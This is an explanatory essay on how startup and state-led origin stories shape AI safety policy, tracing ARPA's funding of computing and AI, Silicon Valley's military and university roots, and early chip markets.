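# How founding myths about AI progress shape safety policy choices

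## What are the two founding stories, and how does a policy argument use them?

People who argue about AI policy often point to where earlier breakthroughs came from and conclude that the next ones will come from the same place if the law allows it. Two accounts of those breakthroughs recur in American debates. In the startup story, they come from small new firms that work without, or against, government and large companies. In the state-led story, they come from governments that set a goal, pay for it and direct the work. Someone who credits startups tends to see a costly safety rule as a threat to the source of progress. Someone who credits the state has less reason to fear government direction and may want much more of it, though a state in a hurry can neglect safety too.

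### The stories in their advocates' words

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes its money by buying stakes in young companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call startups "Little Tech" to set them against large established companies, or incumbents. They list American successes from Edison and Ford through Hughes and Lockheed to SpaceX and Tesla, and conclude that "the path to greatness starts in a garage". Incumbents are the villains in this story because they practise regulatory capture, which means getting the government to adopt rules that only rich companies can live with. On this view regulation is suspect from the start, and Andreessen and Horowitz include AI among the industries they think agencies are being encouraged to hobble.

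Just before the garage line, though, they credit a system that took 150 years to build, including long-term government spending on science. They grant that university, government and corporate laboratories "all played key roles", and the startup is only the "vanguard". This is a fair summary of a complicated history, but they make little use of it afterwards. The agenda proposes changes to environmental rules, immigration, defence purchasing and much else, but nothing on research funding or university laboratories.

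President Donald Trump drew on the state-led story in his executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order sets up a programme of AI-driven science under the Department of Energy and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Here too he concedes something to the other side, since the order enlists "pioneering American businesses" and universities alongside the national laboratories.

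Seventeen days later Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It targets state AI laws, partly on the grounds that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The phrase is brief and doesn't tell the full startup story, but the same administration invoked the Manhattan Project when it wanted the government to direct research and the struggling startup when it wanted fewer rules. This suggests that politicians can use both stories.

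Critics of the AI companies have their own version of the state-led story. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how OpenAI and Anthropic justify their authority, takes up the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that public investment substantially produced the internet, GPS, touchscreens and the research behind deep learning, while private firms took nearly all the commercial gain. People who tell the story this way usually want the state to have a say in what the companies do next, not a crash programme.

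### Why a founding myth need not be false

Anthropologists and historians use "founding myth" to mean a simplified, partly true account of an origin that people retell because it justifies a present arrangement or demand. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, draws on the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who lived among the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea during the First World War. The islanders told of ancestors who came out of the ground at particular places, and these stories "authorized the present", in Schmer-Galunder's phrase, by settling who could claim the land there. Schmer-Galunder thinks Silicon Valley's stories work in the same way, because founders who describe themselves as visionary disruptors are also claiming authority.

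The historian J.C.D. Clark is harsher in Engelsberg Ideas' *How the US origin myth triumphed over history*. Clark calls myths of origin "partial untruths, used to claim authority", but adds that a myth needs some truth in it to be effective. Clark also points out that the choice of a starting date is arbitrary. Americans date their country from 1776, although some of the colonies were a century and a half older. The point applies to industries too. A history of Silicon Valley that opens in a garage will have a different hero from one that opens with a military contract, though every line of both may be accurate.

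Writers who disprove one myth often put another in its place. The American Conservative's *Myth-Busting Silicon Valley* starts from the premise that "every regime has a founding myth", argues that the garage story gets things backwards, and then offers "a better myth", in which the valley was orchards until federal money arrived. The magazine adapted the essay from a case study by American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, so it is best read as advocacy.

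Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, borrow a definition from the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, for whom myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". They are interested in why people keep a story alive. They closely read fourteen documents on AI strategy from China, the United States, France and Germany, including China's 2017 development plan, the report of a 2018 White House summit and a speech by President Emmanuel Macron. They grouped the recurring themes and worked out how these fitted together as an argument, paying less attention to funding figures and rules.

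The argument turned out to be much the same in all four countries. Governments first use history to present AI as inevitable. They describe it either as a break with everything before it or as the latest in a series of national achievements, as when the White House official Michael Kratsios led up to AI at the 2018 summit by citing American oil and medicine. They then present AI as necessary because rival countries will win if their own hesitates. Lastly, they describe the outcome as uncertain, which creates a need for leaders. Bareis and Katzenbach notice that these claims are not quite consistent, because if nothing can stop the technology, it is hard to see what is left for a leader to decide.

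Governments described very different futures for AI. German documents tied it to manufacturing and constitutional values, and French ones to a humanist mission. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for American industry, while the Chinese government wanted AI to help it monitor society and keep order. The claim that "AI is coming and someone must lead" leaves open who should lead, and a policy argument can use a founding story about who led last time to answer that question.

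The study is good evidence about how governments write, but weaker evidence about the effects of that writing. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that a state finds it hard to abandon a vision once it has put money behind it, which they call lock-in, but strategy papers cannot show whether this happened. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) goes further and links stories about AI's future to the policies that people will consider, with those who fear extinction pushing for central control and accelerationists rejecting regulation. The link is plausible, but people could instead be choosing the story that suits a policy they already favour.

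### Three claims inside one argument

An argument from history to policy contains three claims, which speakers tend to combine in one sentence. The origin claim is about who produced a breakthrough, the causal claim is about which feature of the arrangement made it happen, and the transfer claim is that the same arrangement would work for AI now.

SpaceX, which Andreessen and Horowitz put on their garage list, makes a convenient example. Someone might argue that a startup, and not an established aerospace contractor, made reusable rockets routine; that it could do so because the government left it alone; and that lawmakers should therefore leave AI startups alone. (Andreessen and Horowitz do not spell the argument out like this.)

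The origin claim is reasonably sound, since SpaceX was a new firm competing with old ones. The causal claim is doubtful. SpaceX depends on NASA contracts, as The American Conservative points out, and needs a federal licence to launch, so "left alone" poorly describes a company with the government as both customer and safety regulator. Perhaps SpaceX succeeded because it was a new firm with a demanding public buyer. That would lead to a very different policy lesson, even though a startup still did the work.

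Even if the causal claim were true, and freedom from rules had made the difference, the transfer claim could still fail. Learning by failure might suit rockets but not AI. When a rocket explodes, everyone can see it, and the engineers can change the next one. A flaw in an AI model may stay hidden for months, and if people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall it.

The origin claim can also be the only one that is false. If historians found that NASA's own engineers had done the essential work on reusable rockets, SpaceX would be a bad example. Small firms without old habits might still innovate faster, including in AI, but advocates would need a different example to show it.

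Debunking the garage myth weakens the startup story less than its critics tend to assume, because the policy rests on the claim that methods that worked in the past would work today. That claim usually gets the least argument. The American Conservative article, for example, spends most of its length on who paid for Cold War computing and much less on why the same methods would still work.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that people disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that many uses of history do not require the two cases to be similar. For example, one of the reviewed works examines the Baruch Plan,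 the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the suggested lesson is that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That warning holds despite many differences between uranium and software. The transfer claim, however, involves copying a policy directly, which Hatz grants does require close similarity.

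### Four policy terms

Four terms come up wherever the two stories meet actual legislation.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could be available to anyone within about a year. They also say that open weights benefit research and customisation. In July 2026 a group of companies responded to the safety concern in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opens with its own origin story about the open-source programmers of the 1980s. Willison (2026), in *Open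 letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatory companies and quotes their main safety argument, that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe" because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not be able to see them fail.

Public compute is AI computing capacity that governments pay for and share with researchers, startups or agencies. The Genesis order provides for it through national-laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud systems. It can help safety by letting academics run big models they couldn't otherwise afford to run, so they can check companies' claims about them. It can also just produce more powerful models sooner. The safeguards in the Genesis order cover classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, but not how the resulting models behave.

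A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model or its developer. Computation is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate the size of a training run beforehand, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The duty to publish a risk framework and pay for yearly audits falls only on developers that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which excludes anyone working in a garage. Computation is an imperfect measure of danger, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. The bill tells the responsible official to take such advances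 into account, but allows that official only to raise the threshold.

Federal preemption means that a US federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Its effect on safety depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. If Congress passes a weak ceiling, no state can make up for it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected to an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan for this reason. She told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Supporters answer that a single rulebook costs less to follow, and the example they most often cite is small firms.

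Congress has not settled whether federal law should override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would instead set a minimum standard and let more protective state laws survive. By the end of the month, the sponsors had not published the full revised text.

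## What did ARPA contribute to computing and AI?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) is a closer example than the Manhattan Project for the story of state-led progress in computing. The US government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, to protect the country from further technological surprises. (It added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA.) Fuchs, in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, notes that historians have credited the agency with the internet, the personal computer, the laser and Microsoft Windows. That is a long list for an organisation with little more than a hundred staff, and some of it is wrong. ARPA's computing office did change the field, but mostly by funding talented groups generously and leaving them alone, which is not how most people picture a great national project.

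### A psychologist's plan for computers

ARPA began as a space agency, soon lost that work to NASA, and turned to missile defence and detecting nuclear tests. It took up computing because President Kennedy asked in 1961 for better ways to command the armed forces, and no branch of the military yet considered computers its own territory. Jack Ruina, ARPA's first scientist-director, set up the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962 and put the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider in charge. Ruina then spent most of his time on missile defence. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing from an American scientific advisory body, describes Licklider as working largely without direction.

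In 1962, most people who used a computer handed over a batch of work and came back later for the results. Licklider had argued in a 1960 paper that people should instead work with the machine directly, as an aid to thinking.

A computer that cost twice as much gave about four times the power, so one large machine was a better buy than several small ones. But a large machine was too expensive to sit idle while one user thought. Time-sharing solved this by switching the machine between many users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. In 1963 the office started Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop the technique, and spent $25 million on it by 1970. Earlier time-sharing systems existed, but MAC played a significant part in developing the technology. Licklider justified the project to the Pentagon as research on command and control. He later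 told an interviewer that he had wanted themes like "computers are as much for communication as they are for calculation".

About a third of Project MAC's annual budget of $2.3 million went to AI, and this money came with few specific objectives. MIT's AI group had started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. ARPA also paid for AI at Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon University), where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked, and at Stanford, where John McCarthy founded a laboratory in 1963. Two years later, a larger grant let the Stanford group upgrade its computers and start five team projects. Researchers at these places could work on theorem proving, language or robot hands without showing an immediate military use.

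### How the office chose people and spent money

ARPA's method started with choosing office heads. Ruina wanted scientists with ideas of their own, and each head of the computing office picked a successor. Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old computer graphics researcher, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. Robert Taylor followed in 1966 and Lawrence Roberts in 1969. Taylor recalled that he "became heartily subscribed to the Licklider vision of interactive computing". The office therefore kept roughly the same aims for most of a decade.

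Those aims were broad. An office head described a direction, such as interactive computing, and looked for groups that could advance it. ARPA hoped for tenfold improvements and left smaller ones to the armed services. Its managers often had research experience in the fields they funded, so they could judge which researchers were good. The Office of Naval Research, an older and smaller funder, helped by giving small contracts to promising researchers, whom ARPA could then support on a larger scale.

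ARPA made decisions quickly because researchers could send in a proposal without waiting for a call, and the agency could award the contract without a competition. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science, asked outside experts to review proposals, whereas a programme manager at ARPA had to convince only the head of the office and the director of the agency. Taylor could not remember funding a researcher working alone, since individuals could find money elsewhere and interactive computing needed teams. ARPA also concentrated its funding on a few strong universities, while the NSF had to think about spreading its grants around the country.

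ARPA's money came in large blocks that lasted several years, so doctoral students could rely on it until they finished their degrees. In return, ARPA expected its contractors to present and debate their results at annual meetings, and it held separate conferences for graduate students. Perhaps without anyone planning it, the concentration of money also led the favoured universities to train more people than they could hire, and these graduates took ARPA's methods and tools to other universities and to companies.

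In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to computers that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that knew 10,000 words and could understand anyone, but the project's advisers recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Carnegie Mellon's final system, HARPY, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had fully settled beforehand how to run the tests. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency dropped the five-year follow-on that Roberts had intended.

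The programme was still useful. IBM and others continued the research. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech as students at Carnegie Mellon, later founded Dragon Systems, which sold dictation software. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

The National Research Council warns against crediting ARPA's successes to clever management, because the agency mostly used existing contracting methods. It thinks the light touch mattered most, with little paperwork and few detailed specifications. That light touch also had a less attractive side. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Licklider taught at MIT before joining ARPA, gave MIT a great deal of money, went back there to run Project MAC, and then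 returned to ARPA. Haigh concedes that this might look too cosy by modern standards, though he also calls the early results spectacular.

### What the ARPANET was for

Taylor was mainly interested in connecting computers. ARPA was paying for large machines in many places, each with its own programs and users, and a researcher at one site could not easily use the machine at another. In 1966 Taylor started a project to link them and brought in Roberts to run it. Their network, the ARPANET, broke messages into small blocks called packets and sent them over shared lines. In late 1969 it connected its first four sites, which were the Los Angeles and Santa Barbara campuses of the University of California, the University of Utah and the Stanford Research Institute.

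ARPA built this network so that researchers could share computers, although a popular story holds that it was meant to survive a nuclear war. Taylor later denied that war had been the motive, and a network for fighting a war would hardly have started with university researchers. The story probably owes a lot to Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. In the early 1960s he designed a network that could keep working after an attack and that also divided messages into blocks, but the Air Force never built it. There is some truth behind the story, because ARPA had a military reason for setting up a computing office, and Kennedy had wanted command systems that were "better protected", among other things.

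ARPA was one of several contributors to the internet. Donald Davies, a British computer scientist, invented packet switching independently of Baran and named it. In the 1970s DARPA funded the development of rules that let separate networks exchange data. Other public agencies and private companies later turned a research network into something that ordinary people could use.

The claim about the personal computer is weaker. Time-sharing made sense because large machines were better value, and personal computers became practical when cheap chips changed that. ARPA mostly influenced how people use computers. It had paid for much of the early work on graphics and interactive programs, and Taylor later helped run a laboratory at Xerox, the photocopier company, where researchers built an early personal computer in 1973. *Transforming Computer Technology*, Norberg and O'Neill's history of the computing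 office, also seems to avoid the grander claims. In its summary, the publisher credits the office with having "strengthened" time-sharing and "laid the groundwork" for graphics.

### Military money, hype and the Mansfield Amendment

According to Haigh, AI researchers depended so heavily on the government because they needed expensive machines, worked in only a few laboratories, and for decades had little to sell. They had to persuade rich sponsors that a great success was near. In 1960 Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation. Such bold claims impressed military sponsors and the public, but also gave critics an easy target. Research on machine translation, an early favourite of the military, lost its American funding after a government-sponsored panel published a damning report in 1966.

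Historians disagree about how much ARPA's money shaped the research. Paul Edwards, whom Haigh cites, believes that military concerns about command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions, and mentions that McCarthy visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Haigh's account fits better with how little ARPA asked of its AI laboratories, but the two are compatible, since Licklider maintained that AI was a key to better command systems and may well have believed it.

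The Vietnam War had made many Americans uneasy about the military's influence over universities, and in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. Part of the defence authorisation act for 1970, it barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". The amendment was short-lived, but Fuchs credits it with a lasting drop in government funders' patience. Haigh dates the rule that bound ARPA itself to 1973.

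ARPA's own managers were becoming stricter too. Roberts had given AI its own line in the budget, which made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to question. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, required every proposal to answer six questions, including what was new about the idea and what its milestones were. DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers had built the robot Shakey. The National Research Council found that funding for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but that DARPA now wanted interim reports and more tangible results.

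Popular histories often describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when funding and confidence disappeared. Haigh tested this against the membership of the main American society for AI researchers, a special interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery. Membership grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership measures interest and not funding, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a field in collapse. The elite laboratories had lost some of their freedom, and their members were the most likely to write memoirs about it.

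### Can other governments copy it?

Many have tried to copy DARPA. Fuchs lists imitators in the US intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy, and Britain and Germany have since founded their own, ARIA and SPRIND. It is not obvious what they should copy, because DARPA has changed so often. Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001, the universities' share of the money fell by nearly half, and projects had to pass reviews at fixed intervals or lose their funding.

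To find what had stayed the same, Fuchs interviewed about fifty people, including DARPA managers, academics and company researchers, about four semiconductor technologies that DARPA had supported between 1992 and 2008. In one case, a professor showed a manager a graph suggesting that adding germanium to silicon usefully changed its electrical behaviour. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager replied, and asked for a third. The professor faxed a new chart the next day and got a small grant. The manager then called a scientist at IBM who was working on the same thing, and gave IBM about $2 million. DARPA made its researchers present their work to each other at workshops, which they might not have done by choice. Its support also helped persuade IBM to invest its own money, after which DARPA could withdraw.

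Fuchs found managers doing much the same under Tether, although by then they worked mainly with teams led by large companies. On this account, imitators need managers who know a field well enough to see connections that its researchers have missed. The study gives better evidence of how these managers worked than of how much difference they made, because it covers only one DARPA office and has no comparison group of technologies that DARPA ignored.

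Giving managers freedom does not by itself ensure that they take risks. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes an NSF programme that allowed staff to fund risky ideas without outside review from 1990 to 2006. An evaluation found that the programme was very successful at producing transformative science, yet staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available. They had the same kind of discretion as ARPA's managers but were apparently less willing to take risks.

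DARPA often funds several competing approaches to one problem and gives more money to those that meet their milestones. Franzoni and Veugelers think this works when a project can start small and be tested quickly, which is unusual in the natural sciences because so much of the work needs expensive equipment. ARPA also had an advantage in the 1960s because there was very little other money for AI. A government agency funding AI today would be competing with companies that can pay much more for the same people.

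### Which origin claims survive

The early history of AI gives some support to the view that ARPA's role is overstated. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, wrote two influential papers on chess-playing machines in 1950. The 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field had a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. The Air Force funded Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program. In *A Protean Technology*, an article for DARPA's sixtieth anniversary, Everett puts the agency at the forefront of AI's foundations "since 1963". That date is fair, but the field already had its name and its first programs by then.

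The laboratories ARPA favoured also preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for the computer to follow. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which learn from examples. The Navy funded the most important early neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons.

The strongest evidence for ARPA's importance is the scale of its funding. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, an effort that Newell later said "had not been in our wildest imaginings". IBM had helped to start AI, but an internal report in about 1960 argued strongly against supporting it broadly, and the NSF made few grants for computing research in the 1960s. Other military funders might have done more without ARPA, though nobody can say how much. The National Research Council made little use of archives and relied mainly on published accounts and interviews with the leaders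 of AI laboratories, who had reason to be grateful to ARPA. Even so, its figures leave little doubt that ARPA turned a handful of small projects into an academic discipline.

Giving ARPA less credit does little to support the startup story, because most of the others who deserve credit were military agencies, large companies or a charitable foundation. According to the National Research Council, federal money financed most of the country's early digital computers, and before 1960 it paid for roughly three-quarters of the field.

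ARPA made AI a large academic field in the United States, helped spread time-sharing, and paid for the ARPANET and the research that connected it to other networks. It did not found AI, and it did not create the internet or the personal computer alone. In the 1960s ARPA had a military purpose and a broad vision, but it let researchers choose most of the problems, which weakens the story that the state led the work. It began to direct researchers more closely in the 1970s, after most of the achievements that made it famous were under way.

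## Did Silicon Valley grow from garage startups?

In 1938 two engineers, William Hewlett and David Packard, began building electronic devices in a garage in Palo Alto, California. Their company, Hewlett-Packard, became one of the largest technology firms in the world, and in 1989 the garage became a state landmark, with a plaque reading "Birthplace of Silicon Valley". Historians of the region also credit several public bodies, of which ARPA was only one. The armed forces and the space agency NASA bought many of the valley's early products. Stanford University trained engineers, and most founders worked at established companies before starting their own, though the new firms still did things that nobody else was doing.

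### Where the founders had worked

Audia and Rider (2005), in *A Garage and an Idea*, compared where people think startups begin with where they do begin. They asked 204 business students how many entrepreneurs start in a garage, basement, dormitory room or kitchen, and the average guess was 48 per cent. Among 79 people in California surveyed by telephone, it was 30 per cent. The researchers then drew 90 names at random from a list of American startups that had received venture capital in late 2004, and learned the founding stories of 32. Eight of these, or 25 per cent, had started in such a place or elsewhere in a founder's home, and all eight stayed only until they found an office.

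The telephone sample was therefore about right, and garage startups do exist. Audia and Rider think people draw the wrong lesson from them. In 29 of the 32 firms, the business was related to the founders' earlier experience, and half the firms had founders who had already worked together. They also cite larger studies with similar findings, including one in which 70 per cent of 890 founders had started businesses closely related to their previous jobs.

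The sample is small, at 32 firms, and includes only firms that investors had already chosen to fund. Investors probably prefer experienced founders, so founders of new businesses in general may be less experienced. This is still the right group to study for AI policy, because venture firms speak for the companies they fund.

HP and Apple, the two most famous garage companies, also fit the pattern. Packard had worked at General Electric. Hewlett developed HP's first real product, an audio oscillator, in the Stanford laboratory of Frederick Terman, who had taught both men and arranged jobs and fellowships for them. The garage lacked space and equipment, so they built many of their early devices at a nearby engineering firm. They moved out of the garage after about a year.

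Steve Wozniak was working at HP when he designed the first Apple computer, and Steve Jobs was at the games company Atari. They offered the machine to their employers, and both companies turned it down. Mike Markkula, who had worked at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and retired in his early thirties, then put in $92,000, secured a bank credit line and helped write the business plan. Apple's founders learned their trade at incumbents, which fits poorly with the view that startups and incumbents are natural enemies. The two rejections are also good evidence that startups are needed.

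### Radio tubes, Stanford and the armed forces

The historian Christophe Lécuyer begins *Making Silicon Valley* in the 1920s, with the radio amateurs and small radio manufacturers around San Francisco. He argues that the region grew because its firms developed unusual skills in manufacturing, product engineering and management. Several early firms made vacuum tubes, which amplified electrical signals before transistors replaced them. One of them, Eitel-McCullough, became the largest maker of radar tubes during the Second World War, according to *Bugos on Lecuyer, Making Silicon Valley* (2008). In *From tubes to chips*, a review of Lécuyer's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist Kenneth Flamm calls the region of that time "Vacuum Valley". The region's suppliers of materials and equipment later served the semiconductor industry.

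This account supports the startup story more than many do, because the first firms were small and grew out of a hobby. But military orders made them large, and after the war only those that kept the military interested in new tubes prospered. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002) follows one of them, Varian Associates. Its co-founder Russell Varian had invented a microwave tube in the 1930s with a $100 research grant from Stanford. The company's first major contract was for atomic bomb fuses, and a $1.5 million loan from the Defense Department paid for its laboratory on Stanford land. By the early 1960s, military customers accounted for 65 per cent of sales. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cut purchases in 1963, Varian began losing money.

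Terman obtained Navy money for tube research at Stanford, urged staff and students to start companies, and sat on the board of at least one of those companies. Large defence contractors also came to the valley, where Lockheed's missile and space division still employed 20,000 people in 1990, according to Heinrich.

The historian Margaret O'Mara calls the postwar valley an "entrepreneurial Galapagos" because unusual kinds of companies, investors, law firms and universities developed there together, in some isolation from the East Coast (Hackford 2019, *The Valley and the “Swamp”*). On her account, federal spending on the Cold War and the space race got this system started, partly because new firms could compete for the contracts. But she explains in OneZero's *The Hidden History of How the Government Kick-Started Silicon Valley* that the government wanted missiles and spacecraft and had no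 plan to create a technology industry.

### The first customers for the chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, an established company, demonstrated the first working circuit in 1958 without government funding. Robert Noyce of Fairchild, a startup less than two years old, soon devised a version that factories could mass-produce. The armed services were all funding research on smaller electronics at the time, but they had chosen other designs. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) quotes an earlier MIT study that concluded almost no major semiconductor invention came directly from a defence-sponsored project.

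Almost nobody except the government wanted to buy the early chips. They were expensive, and IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its new range of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic gives the following breakdown of the market, in which some figures for the first three years are estimates.

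| Year | US chips sold to the federal government ($ million) | US chips sold to everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government's share fell by nearly two-thirds in six years, even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold, because private purchases rose from nothing to $197 million a year. Over the whole period the government bought about 49 per cent of the chips by value, so The American Conservative must be wrong that NASA alone made up 60 per cent of the market in the 1960s. Apollo's order was also smaller than its fame suggests. Computer History Museum's *1962* gives the order as 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $6 million at most, while the government spent about $111 million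 on chips between 1962 and 1965.

Slomovic thinks the early orders mattered for more than the money. The military's high prices for the first units made it worthwhile for companies to enter the business, and its large orders gave them the practice they needed to cut costs. Government buyers also wanted a second supplier for each product, so companies had to share their know-how.

Noyce wanted the government as a customer, but not as a sponsor of research. He claimed that military money never exceeded 4 per cent of Fairchild's research budget, and he doubted that many officers could judge the work. Refusing the money let Fairchild keep patent rights that the government would otherwise have claimed. But the 4 per cent figure understates how much the company depended on military money. According to Heinrich, profits from Minuteman contracts paid for Fairchild's development of the planar process,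 a way of making flat transistors under a protective layer. Noyce's chip relied on this process.

### Why Boston fell behind

Federal money cannot explain why Silicon Valley overtook its main rival, the cluster of firms along Route 128 around Boston. The Boston area had military contracts and MIT. In 1970 it had more than 90,000 high-tech jobs and the valley had 60,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*. By 1990 the valley had 265,000 and Route 128 had 150,000.

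AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of economic development, tried to explain this in her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*. Economists often say that firms benefit from being near one another, but firms in both Silicon Valley and the Boston area had that benefit. In *Inside-Out*, Saxenian (1996) uses the comparison to suggest that this idea has limits. In her view, the valley had two advantages. Skilled workers moved easily between employers, and computer makers bought parts from networks of specialist suppliers, whereas Boston's large firms did more of the work in-house.

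Economists later used employment data to test the claim that Silicon Valley's workers change jobs often, as Postrel describes in *In Silicon Valley, Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation*. Computer workers in the valley did change employers more often than those in similar clusters outside California. Rates elsewhere in California were also high, which suggests that state law played a part. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the law is the reason, a restriction on employers has done much to help the valley's startups.

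Heinrich criticises Saxenian for leaving out a detailed account of defence contracting. The valley's makers of missiles, satellites and electronic-warfare equipment were producing specialised goods in small batches decades before commercial chipmakers adopted this approach in the 1980s. He may well be right that the methods came from defence work. But Boston had plenty of defence work too, so Saxenian's explanation of the difference between the regions still holds.

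### The chip industry turns to Washington

For about fifteen years, chipmakers gladly sold to the government but otherwise wanted it to leave them alone. Estruth, in *The Real Developmental Engine*, dates the valley's first major bust to President Nixon's defence cuts in the early 1970s. A few years later electronics manufacturers formed the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbied for lower taxes, less regulation and protection from Japanese competitors. Estruth credits President Reagan's military spending with helping to revive the industry in the 1980s.

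That account fits the missile and satellite makers better than the chipmakers. Federal purchases of all semiconductors fell from $247 million in 1969 to $201 million in 1973, according to Slomovic, while total shipments more than doubled to about $3.5 billion. Japanese competition was probably the stronger reason for chipmakers to seek help. In 1986 they won an agreement that limited Japanese sales of memory chips, and American computer makers then struggled to find enough memory chips.

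The industry and the government also set up SEMATECH, a research consortium in Texas that aimed to improve chip manufacturing. The government contributed $100 million a year, and fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel and AT&T, contributed $150 million. Noyce, who had once kept military research money out of Fairchild, was its chief executive. American chipmakers regained the largest share of the world market in the early 1990s. Intel's success with processors and Korean competition with Japan in memory chips also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to SEMATECH.

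The Pentagon had less success when it tried to lead chip technology itself. The government had been the chip industry's main customer, but by 1979 the military was buying only about a tenth of American semiconductors, and manufacturers no longer designed their best products for it. The Pentagon started a programme to develop very fast military chips. The programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, and by 1988 only one aircraft was receiving the new chips. Intel, which had refused to take part, partly because it feared security restrictions, was by then finishing a processor with more than a million transistors.

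### The public roots of the personal computer

In 1998 Bill Gates said that the personal computer industry had grown up "without any government involvement". The political scientist Glenn Fong disputes this in a chapter of Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham's *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (2019), tracing windows, icons and the mouse to their origins. Microsoft modelled Windows on Apple's Macintosh. Apple had changed its plans after Steve Jobs and his colleagues visited Xerox in 1979 and saw the Alto, an early personal computer. Robert Taylor's group had built the Alto after Taylor left ARPA, and he had recruited many of its members from ARPA-funded laboratories. The group took the mouse from Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute, whose work was supported by the Air Force, NASA and ARPA.

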